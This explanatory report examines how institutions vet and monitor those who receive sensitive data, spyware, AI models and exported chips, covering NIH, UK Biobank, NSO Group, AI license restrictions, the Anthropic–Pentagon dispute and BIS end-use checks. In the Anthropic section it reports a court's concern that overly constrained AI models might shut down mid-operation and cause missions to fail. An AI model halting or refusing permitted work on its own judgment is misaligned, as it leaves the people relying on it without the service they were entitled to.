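
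In 2021 NIH found that Pesta had committed misconduct with the Philadelphia data and suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. Cleveland State fired him the next year. He had published nothing based on the ABCD data by then, but the ban still came too late. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the two studies, and a book that Fuerst and his colleagues published in 2024 mentions ABCD about 200 times. Pesta said he had destroyed the data as instructed, but could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy.

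Scientists noticed this misuse because the group published its analyses. The geneticist Kevin Bird, for example, complained to NIH about Pesta. Private use would have been far harder to find. Kirkegaard wrote in one email that the data would be useful even for analyses the group never published, because the group could check its beliefs privately.

McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH's genetic data went to someone improperly, was used for an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about 1,460 for every known incident. But in 2025 GAO found that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads and might be missing violations that researchers did not report. The true rate of incidents could be close to the known rate or many times higher.

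NIH has since tightened its rules. According to the ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, researchers who want the ABCD data must take training in responsible use, pass a test, work at an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. It also reports that NIH has barred the offender from future access. The training should help people who don't know the rules, but Pesta's group knew them well enough to word its requests to get around them. The rule on past misconduct would help more, provided it covers people still under investigation, as Pesta was when NIH approved his second request.

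The families learned about this from the newspaper. The ABCD Study explained in its *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* that the applicant had given misleading information and that the data contained no names or addresses. That protects the children's privacy, but it does little for families who object to the conclusions people drew from their children's brain scans.

### UK Biobank, 2024 to 2026

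UK Biobank accepts researchers from around the world for health-related research in the public interest. Its staff check each institution's research record, look into each researcher's background and run the names through sanctions software. An access committee reviews the projects and sends some to ethics advisers. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains that UK Biobank does this vetting itself under a general approval from an outside ethics committee, so that committee doesn't judge individual projects.

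The first recent controversy involved the same circle as the ABCD case. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that a far-right network had gained access to UK Biobank data. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) called the article "highly misleading and irresponsible" and its claims unfounded. According to McIntire, the newspaper also reported that the British side had blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues as "not bona fide researchers." If so, reviewers stopped the people they recognized. The dispute is over whether anyone else got the data for them. UK Biobank would find that hard to rule out because it had let researchers download files for 12 years.

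In March 2026 The Guardian reported that some researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank participants' data online when they published their computer code. Rory Collins, who runs the biobank, responded by telling participants that it had no evidence of any participant being unwillingly identified in 14 years. Scientific journals often require authors to publish their code, so these researchers were probably doing what they had said they would do, but carelessly. Closer scrutiny of their purpose would not have helped.

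A more serious breach followed within weeks. On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a secondhand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000. An oversight committee's report for UK Biobank (2026) traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals.

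| Approved project | How the data got out, as far as UK Biobank knows | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a registered colleague's login | UK Biobank banned the hospital |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained. A screenshot matched this project, but the dataset matched another one, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | UK Biobank banned both hospitals and may reconsider after its investigation |
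| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account | UK Biobank banned the hospital |

The explanations for Second Xiangya and Tongji come from the hospitals' own lead researchers, and the committee warns that UK Biobank could not verify them independently. It believes nobody bought data through the listings, although a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from one of them.

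If the hospitals' accounts are right, the committee may have judged the purpose of these projects correctly, since the applicants were real hospitals proposing health research and the people who took the data had never applied for it. UK Biobank checks publications against the approved projects and their authors against its list of registered users. That can catch a scientist who drifts into another subject, but people who sell the data have no reason to publish.

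The weak point was that nobody checked whether the results researchers downloaded contained participants' records. Since 2024 UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its own online platform, where they could still download their results but no longer the records. The sellers apparently altered the tables of records and exported them as results. UK Biobank had already planned an automated check for 2027, having estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff.

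An independent expert who advised the committee wrote that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank may not have learned of the listings, because none of its controls had detected them. The committee also found that about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted data they had downloaded. Some may have ignored the reminders. UK Biobank had the right to audit these institutions all along, and the committee has now told it to start with the riskiest.

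The sanctions affected researchers well beyond the hospitals that lost control of the data. Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) described the incident to members of Parliament on April 23. The same day, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and emailed 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen the platform in early May. Collins later announced in *UKB-RAP* a phased return from September for institutions that had met all their obligations. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that by October 22 an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data authorities.

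Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and stalled funded projects. For them, the closure amounted to a false refusal that lasted about half a year. It happened largely because UK Biobank could not quickly tell a results file from a file of stolen data.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that data holders should keep the review before access and also supervise researchers, in proportion to the risk, for as long as they have the data. The April breach supports that view, because stricter questions about purpose would have delayed the three hospitals' research and probably left the data just as easy to export.

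### NSO Group and its government customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus that can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. It sells only to government agencies, and its contracts limit Pegasus to investigations of terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defense ministry must license the exports, so a customer needs approval from both the company and the state.

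A spyware buyer's purpose is unusually hard to judge because the approved and forbidden uses look so alike. Police use the same software in the same way to hack a kidnapper's phone or a reporter's, and the same agency may do both. NSO therefore has to predict how an agency will behave from its country's human rights record, laws and courts.

NSO published figures on this review in its 2021 *Transparency and Responsibility Report*. It had 60 customers in 40 countries and had ruled out sales to 55 countries. In the year to April 2021, it turned down about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals over human rights concerns. It valued all the business it had refused at more than $300 million. Since 2016, it had disconnected five customers after investigating misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million.

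If the figures are right, NSO gave up enough money to suggest that its reviews were more than a formality. But NSO produced the figures itself, and the value of a refused deal is partly a guess because the sale never happened.

Within weeks, in July 2021, a group of news organizations working with Amnesty International published a very different picture. They reported on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets, and linked the numbers to at least ten governments. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, either an infection or an attempt, on 37. NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' targets. The traces show that Pegasus was used against journalists and activists, whom the contracts should have protected. Even if the reporters were right about the list, the results can't be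 used to estimate how often customers abuse Pegasus, because the phones were not a random sample.

The misuse continued after that publicity. In January 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that somebody had used Pegasus against 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador, with infections as late as November 2021. Also in November 2021, BIS put NSO on its Entity List, saying that the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists.

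NSO disconnected five customers in about five years, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. That number does not show how many abusive customers NSO missed, but outside investigators kept finding victims in countries where the company had not announced any action. The investigators had a great advantage over NSO because victims handed them their phones. NSO said it could not see whom its customers were targeting and had to ask customers for their records when it investigated a complaint. If a customer was secretly hacking reporters, nobody would have cause to complain until a reporter found out.

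It is disputed how little NSO could see of its customers' targeting. WhatsApp sued the company over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users, and argued from internal testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. If so, NSO had more technical control than an exporter who has shipped a machine, and it chose an arrangement that kept it from knowing the targets. According to papers from the case unsealed in 2024, NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, which the judge later reduced to about $4 million while barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

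TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that NSO's report for 2025 gave no figures for customers it had refused, investigated, suspended or cut off, so outsiders cannot repeat even this rough comparison for that year.

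## Use restrictions in AI licenses and who enforces them

NSO chose its customers and limited by contract what they could do with Pegasus. Developers who publish an AI model for anyone to download usually set similar limits in a license, but they don't choose who gets the model. Honest users can learn the limits from the license. There is little sign that it stops anyone else, since a developer rarely learns of a breach and may not have a good legal claim when it does.

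### What the license contains

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, came out in August 2022 under a license called CreativeML Open RAIL-M. The license lets anyone copy, change, share or sell the model without paying a fee. In return, users agree not to use it for certain purposes, including harassing people, spreading false information in order to hurt someone, and giving medical advice.

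Another clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a new model built from it, to hold recipients to at least the same restrictions. If a studio adapts Stable Diffusion to draw cartoon animals and a hobbyist then adapts the studio's version, the original restrictions should still apply to the hobbyist, even if the hobbyist has never dealt with the original developer.

Meta publishes its Llama language models under its own license, with a separate acceptable use policy. Meta may terminate the license of anyone who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. But Meta can't erase the user's copy, so termination has little effect unless the user obeys or Meta goes to court.

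Normally nobody reviews the licensee beforehand. Meta vetted applicants for the first LLaMA in 2023, but somebody leaked the model files within days. For later versions, Meta has asked people for little more than a name and an affiliation, and other sites offer copies without asking for this information. The Llama license does require the owner of a service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta decides on case by case. That clause seems aimed at Meta's largest competitors and has little to do with misuse.

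Someone who dislikes the restrictions can often choose another model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that RAIL licenses cover 12.1% of models, while open-source licenses cover 61.5%. Several prominent model families, including Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, have been released under open-source licenses with no behavioral restrictions.

### From a breach to a judgment

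Suppose a website uses a version of Stable Diffusion to turn ordinary photos of women into fake nudes. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point to sexual images made without consent as a perfect test case because almost all licenses for downloadable image generators prohibit them.

To enforce a use restriction against a website, a model's developer first has to find out about the violation. This is difficult when the website runs the model on its own machines, because the developer has no record of the requests and a picture doesn't reliably show which model made it. The developer then has to identify whoever runs the site, who may be hiding behind the kind of shell company that people can buy by email.

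Even if the developer knows who runs the site, it needs a legal right that the site has violated, and whether it has one is the most disputed question. To win more than token damages for breach of contract, it also has to show a loss, which is hard for a developer that gave the model away. The women in the pictures suffered the harm, but they never signed the license and generally can't sue under it. A court could order the site to stop, but the order may have no effect if the operator lives in a country that doesn't enforce American judgments.

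San Francisco's city attorney avoided some of these problems in 2024 by suing the owners of such websites under California's unfair competition law. The city could sue without enforcing a license or having suffered a loss itself, but it still had to find the owners.

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its use restrictions much more easily, because it can ban an account without going to court. When a political group used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the account of the chatbot's developer.

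### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have much to license. A copyright license is permission to do something that would otherwise be infringement, such as copying a program. If a user breaks a condition of the license, the owner can sue over the copying. But if nobody owns a copyright in the model, people don't need permission to copy it, and the developer can't stop them by withdrawing permission.

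The valuable part of a downloadable model is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. US copyright protects what humans create, but an automated training process produces the weights. Even if the engineers' choices made them authors, a court might well find the weights purely functional and therefore unprotected. A developer could try to claim the weights as a database of its training material, but most of that material comes from other people, and developers facing copyright suits tend to argue that their models hardly ever store it.

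Even if a developer owned the copyright in its model, it might not be able to enforce every use restriction under copyright law. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission, from covenants, which are promises that the owner can enforce only under contract law. In a 2010 case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, a federal appeals court held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the term is connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Giving medical advice isn't one of those rights, so a ban on it may be only a covenant. The distinction also affects damages, because courts can award them for copyright infringement without proof of loss.

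Use restrictions can also be hard to enforce under contract law. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy of the model from a third party may never have agreed to the license. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley think clauses against building a competing model would be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses.

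Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about this, because developers can use the same terms against people they should leave alone. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once threatened in its terms to recover its losses from users who knowingly infringed copyright. It removed the threat after complaints from researchers who were investigating whether its model reproduced copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those.

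California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to label AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labels working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled them must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because these duties come from a statute, they should depend less on who owns the weights.

Henderson and Lemley are predicting how American courts would rule, and they had no test case to rely on. Courts might still find enough human creativity in a model for copyright protection, or enforce the terms as ordinary contracts.

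### The case for the licenses

Danish Contractor and colleagues made the original argument for these licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They presented licensing as a legally enforceable way for developers, data suppliers and others to decide how people may reuse a system, and meant it to complement legislation. Licensing is attractive because a developer may know about a model's weaknesses years before a legislature does, and can quickly write a new clause.

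For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), Daniel McDuff and colleagues examined the licenses in more than 170,000 model repositories and interviewed researchers who had released well-known models under responsible-AI terms. By then developers were writing many different versions of use restrictions. They argue for standard clauses, because a confusing variety could weaken all of them, but would leave room for special restrictions in fields such as medicine.

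Standard wording would mostly help people who want to comply. A hospital has a reputation and money to lose, so its lawyers will probably read the license and may reject a model whose terms forbid medical advice, without checking whether a court would enforce them. A fake-nudes website has less to lose, and its owner probably wouldn't read the license anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects organizations like the hospital have dropped because of these terms, though that figure would best support the RAIL argument.

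### How many restrictions survive

Researchers have studied the narrower question of whether license terms stay with AI models when they are reused. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licenses from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to software projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code.

The researchers collected license information for about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets. To find where the models were used, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They then analyzed the code to exclude files that only named a model in a comment, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They identified each project's licenses with a scanning program and compared them with the licenses of the models the project used.

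In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's license conflicted with the model's. Most of these conflicts involved licenses written specifically for machine learning, which include those with use restrictions. In 109,214 links, about 30% of all those studied, programmers had put a project using such a model under a permissive license, which allows nearly anything. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with a machine-learning license kept a license of that kind. The figure was 25.3% for copyleft licenses, which require people who share modified software to keep it open.

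The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licenses. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links with a compatibility table from an earlier study, the rate was 1.1%, and with the European Union's it was 3.2%. They argue, fairly, that these older tools miss the special duties in AI licenses. But many programs don't contain a copy of the model. They name it, and the user's computer downloads it from Hugging Face, which displays the original license. Whether the programmer has to repeat the terms in that case is arguable, so the true rate of breaches could be well below 35.5%.

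A missing clause is also different from misuse. A recipe app may omit the restrictions without harming anyone, and someone may harass people using a copy that still has every restriction. Someone building a harassment tool is unlikely to publish the code on GitHub, where researchers could find it.

The conflicts seem to come more from carelessness than defiance. The researchers estimate that programmers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects just by choosing a different license. But the clause that carries restrictions forward depends on each programmer in the chain to pass them on, and apparently very few do, so a person at the end of the chain may break the original developer's rules without knowing they exist.

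### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-documented breach of a Llama use restriction became public because the people involved published papers about it. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

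The researchers had trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say in their paper whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and the reporters could not confirm what it could do. Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called the amount of training data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved.

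There were other examples besides ChatBIT. Two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer with military ties described using Llama to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air, and another paper covered the model's use in policing.

Meta's policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage," so ChatBIT seems to be a clear breach. A Meta official told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use was unauthorized and broke the policy. Meta knew who some of the researchers were and where they worked, which is more than most developers learn about a violator, but it still had no practical remedy. The doubts about copyright and the absence of lost sales would have weakened a lawsuit. An American court also has little power over a Chinese military institute, and canceling the license would not have removed the researchers' copies of the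 model.

End-use reviewers would probably have rejected an application from the Academy of Military Science. The researchers could then have tried to get a copy from someone else or used a Chinese model.

Within days of the report, Meta was letting US military contractors use Llama for similar purposes, according to Fortune (2024). A supplier can make exceptions to its own terms, but this one shows that the ban reflected Meta's choice of customers more than a judgment that the model was unfit for military work.

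Meta had tried stronger measures the year before, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of LLaMA. Those notices concerned the copying of the files, not their use. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was plain. There is no known lawsuit or takedown based on a use forbidden by a RAIL or Llama license.

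### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about whether the contract should include use restrictions at all. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin described these prohibitions as "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model,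 so it relied on the department to comply.

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. The department held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

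At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he later formalized under two laws.

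Part of the case against Anthropic concerned a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has few ways to find out besides asking, and other suppliers may decide not to ask if doing so can count against them.

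Two courts reached different conclusions. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also found that the department had seen no security risk in the restrictions before the dispute. It had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions already in place. She accepted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

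In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority was concerned that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior through training and that the department will need new versions. They held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and did not question the company's motives.

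Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive interference, and did not think Congress had meant it for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic kept its terms and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. Its refusal limits what the department can do with Claude, but it doesn't prevent autonomous weapons or mass surveillance built on another developer's model. Hegseth told the company in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

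The appeals court's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

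## Inspecting goods after delivery and acting on the results

Officials can visit the buyer of an exported machine, whereas a developer that has published an AI model cannot inspect every copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made almost 1,800 visits after delivery in fiscal 2025. Some of these visits uncover missing goods or buyers that don't exist, but they reach a very small share of shipments. Auditors also found in 2026 that BIS had been slow to act on many of the bad results.

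### How BIS checks a shipment

Suppose the Thai flood-forecasting company has had its 500 chips for six months. BIS would check on them in five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes these steps in its audit of export controls on Russia and Belarus.

A specialist at BIS first has to pick this shipment out of millions, using shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. BIS's guidelines give priority to high-risk goods, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern, so advanced chips in a country with a raised risk of diversion would be a natural choice. A supervisor has to approve the selection.

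To schedule the visit, the specialist notifies the company, the Thai government or both, and the US embassy helps arrange it. The specialist also asks the US manufacturer for the license and its conditions, the invoice, the shipping documents and, if possible, pictures of the product. Advance notice gives an honest company time to find its records, but it also lets a dishonest company borrow chips to show the inspector.

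An export control officer, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) official posted to a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. These officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*. For countries outside any officer's area, BIS can send two special agents from the United States. The visiting officials ask to see the chips, compare them with the paperwork and try to find out how the company uses them. A company intent on deceiving them can prepare for the visit, and prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case faked an inspection.

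The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings:

- Favorable means that the company has the chips and is using them as the license allows.
- Unfavorable means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as 200 missing chips or a military customer.
- Unverified means that the officer could not finish the check. The company may have refused entry or moved away, or nobody could say where the chips were.

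The specialist should enter the results in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating. After a favorable rating, BIS does nothing more. After an unfavorable one, the specialist has to put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. The lead is a preliminary inquiry that may become a criminal or civil case. The watch list alerts reviewers if the company's name later appears in a license application. A company with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the Unverified List, a separate list of foreign parties that BIS has been unable to confirm as genuine. Parties on the Unverified List face tighter restrictions on what they can buy.

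An unverified rating would go to a company that has vanished with its chips, because the officer can't prove where they went, but also to an honest company whose government refused to let the officer in. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put companies on the Unverified List, and eventually the Entity List, if their governments kept blocking checks. The policy probably helped BIS get into China (including Hong Kong), where it approved 62 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2022 and 238 the following year.

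Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before a license decision. The other 97% came after delivery, so their value depends on whether BIS uses the results to refuse the next sale, punish someone or investigate the buyer's other purchases.

### What BIS did with the results

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS approved 642 verifications there, while US companies made 9.35 million exports to the two places, or about 14,600 exports for each verification.

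Of the 642 files, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. In 23 of these cases, nobody had made the visit. The unchecked goods were worth about $1.75 million, and BIS had wanted to check them for reasons such as a possible link to weapons of mass destruction or a military buyer.

Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialists had yet to rate the results and send them to a supervisor. They should have done so within ten days for a favorable result and five for a bad one. Half of the 76 files had been open for more than a year, and eight of those for at least two years. In 13 cases with bad results, the Chinese parties were missing from the watch list, and in five cases the specialist had not opened a lead. After the auditors pointed this out, BIS added the missing parties, opened leads or did both.

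This happened because BIS's case system cannot send reminders about overdue files. Supervisors had to open each file to find the late ones, and managers learned about the 99 files from the auditors.

The Russia and Belarus audit found similar problems later in the process, after supervisors had closed the files. It covers 676 end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk goods going to those two countries, so specialists look mainly for goods that might reach them through other countries. Officers rated 544 of the checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

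Specialists failed to open a lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. After the 94 unverified checks, they added the company to the watch list promptly in only 26 cases. In 53 cases they took between two months and almost two years (706 days), and in 15 they never added the company. BIS told the auditors that adding a company should take days, and blamed the delays on its workload while the United States was adding sanctions on Russia. During such a delay, the company could appear in a new license application without triggering a watch list alert.

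Even a clear warning does not always lead to action. In one case, a company that was supposed to have received goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

The auditors also looked at the paperwork for 157 checks. In 111, specialists had left shipping records or evidence from the visit out of the case system. When asked, the specialists found further documents for 79, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had often decided the final rating from the officer's summary without seeing the supporting photographs or invoices.

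Problems began with choosing which shipments to check. Eight specialists selected the checks, and most of them did not know about or use BIS's main targeting guide. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. They searched millions of records by hand in spreadsheets, a task that a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. In 2020, auditors had already reported inconsistent targeting and files left open for years. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced only explain how to enter data.

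BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus during the audit period and had closed only seven. A low number is expected, because a case usually takes four to five years to investigate and close. With so few closed cases, the auditors could not judge whether BIS punishes violators as its policies require, and they dropped that part of the audit.

### BIS's objections and the meaning of the rates

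BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit but rejected the overall finding that it had not done enough to enforce export controls there. It said end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that the checks are the main way BIS verifies that buyers still have the goods and use them properly.

BIS has a point about the wording. In fiscal 2025 it also made 705 detentions and 232 seizures of shipments, which can stop goods from reaching a buyer, and the auditors did not assess that work. But other enforcement doesn't excuse the 23 visits that nobody made. BIS also blamed the previous administration, although the audit period began more than a year before that administration took office.

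In the Russia audit, the auditors complained that BIS checks less than 1% of all exports. BIS answered that most exports are outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm products, don't need a national security inspection. BIS is right, and the share of risky shipments it checks would be a more useful figure, but the audits do not give one.

BIS then argued that its checks work, citing the almost 20% of Russia and Belarus checks that were "non-favorable." That figure combines two ratings, one for the 5.6% of checks in which officers found signs of a violation and one for the 13.9% they could not complete. The auditors' summary of BIS's letter wrongly describes the whole 20% as unfavorable.

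Officers find problems when they look, but neither 5.6% nor 20% is an estimate of how much diversion there is. Specialists choose shipments that already look suspicious, so applying the failure rate for those shipments to all exports would probably overstate diversion. Among risky shipments, the rate could instead understate it, since a skilled smuggler may never look suspicious enough for a visit, or may pass one. The auditors noted that BIS has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

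The auditors and BIS also disagreed about how many checks are enough. The auditors wanted BIS to work out a suitable number for high-risk shipments. BIS refused because it thought a fixed number would push officers to rush visits. That can happen, but the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets annual targets for checks.

### Inspections of exported weapons

The State Department runs a similar program, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other military equipment that private companies export. The department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavorable, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary of the department's latest report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

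The State Department's 27% is not directly comparable to the 5.6% in the Russia and Belarus audit because the two agencies define "unfavorable" differently. Blue Lantern officials apply it to a buyer who refuses to cooperate or whom they cannot find, while BIS would normally call those checks unverified. BIS's combined figure of almost 20% is a fairer comparison, although the two agencies check different goods in different places. Blue Lantern also includes checks before licensing and between licensing and shipment, while nearly all of BIS's recent visits came after delivery.

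Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable result, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 29 cases, officials had damaging information about a foreign party or considered the party unreliable. They could not confirm the order or delivery in 20 cases. In nine they could not confirm that a party existed, and in five they found insecure storage. Some cases must have had more than one reason, because these counts add up to more than the number of unfavorable results.

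The overall rate fell from more than a third in fiscal 2024, as reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. Buyers may have behaved better, or officials may have picked different cases. The regional figures are even harder to interpret. The unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from about 17% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks that officials started in 2025, or roughly 16, so a handful of buyers could have caused the whole change.

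When a Blue Lantern check has an unfavorable result, officials can deny the application, remove a party from a license, add names to a watch list or refer the case for enforcement. The watch list has about 295,000 entries, and staff reviewed more than 173,000 possible matches in 2025. GAO has recommended that the State Department share relevant information from the watch list with its own bureau that reviews firearms exports licensed by BIS.

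Follow-up also looks weak for weapons that the US government itself transfers to its partners. The State Department has reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019. That is not a reliable count of serious violations, because GAO found that the department could not show it had decided whether most known incidents met the legal test for reporting.

European governments long relied on buyers' written promises not to pass weapons on. Switzerland started inspecting after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria in 2012. It may now require buyers to let Swiss officials inspect the weapons on site. Germany announced a trial of post-shipment controls in 2015 and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. The trial concentrated on small arms sold to governments outside the European Union, NATO and a few close partners.

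Guns suit this kind of inspection fairly well. Each has a serial number, so an inspector can ask a police force to produce particular rifles and will notice if it brings out others. But a police force could use its rifles against peaceful protesters and have every one back in the armory for the inspection. The inspectors' own government may also be reluctant to accuse the foreign government they are visiting.

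### The odds of catching a smuggler

A small number of well-chosen visits can still catch somebody who diverts goods repeatedly. Let p be the chance that BIS checks a diverted shipment, d the chance that a check exposes the diversion, and k the number of shipments a smuggler diverts. One shipment escapes detection with probability 1 − pd. If the checks are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − pd)^k, so the chance that BIS catches at least one is:

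1 − (1 − pd)^k

In fiscal 2024, BIS approved 174 verifications for 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong. If it had picked shipments at random, each would have had about a 0.01% chance of being checked. Even if every check of a diverted shipment had detected the diversion, a smuggler who diverted 100 shipments would have had only about a 1% chance of being caught by these checks.

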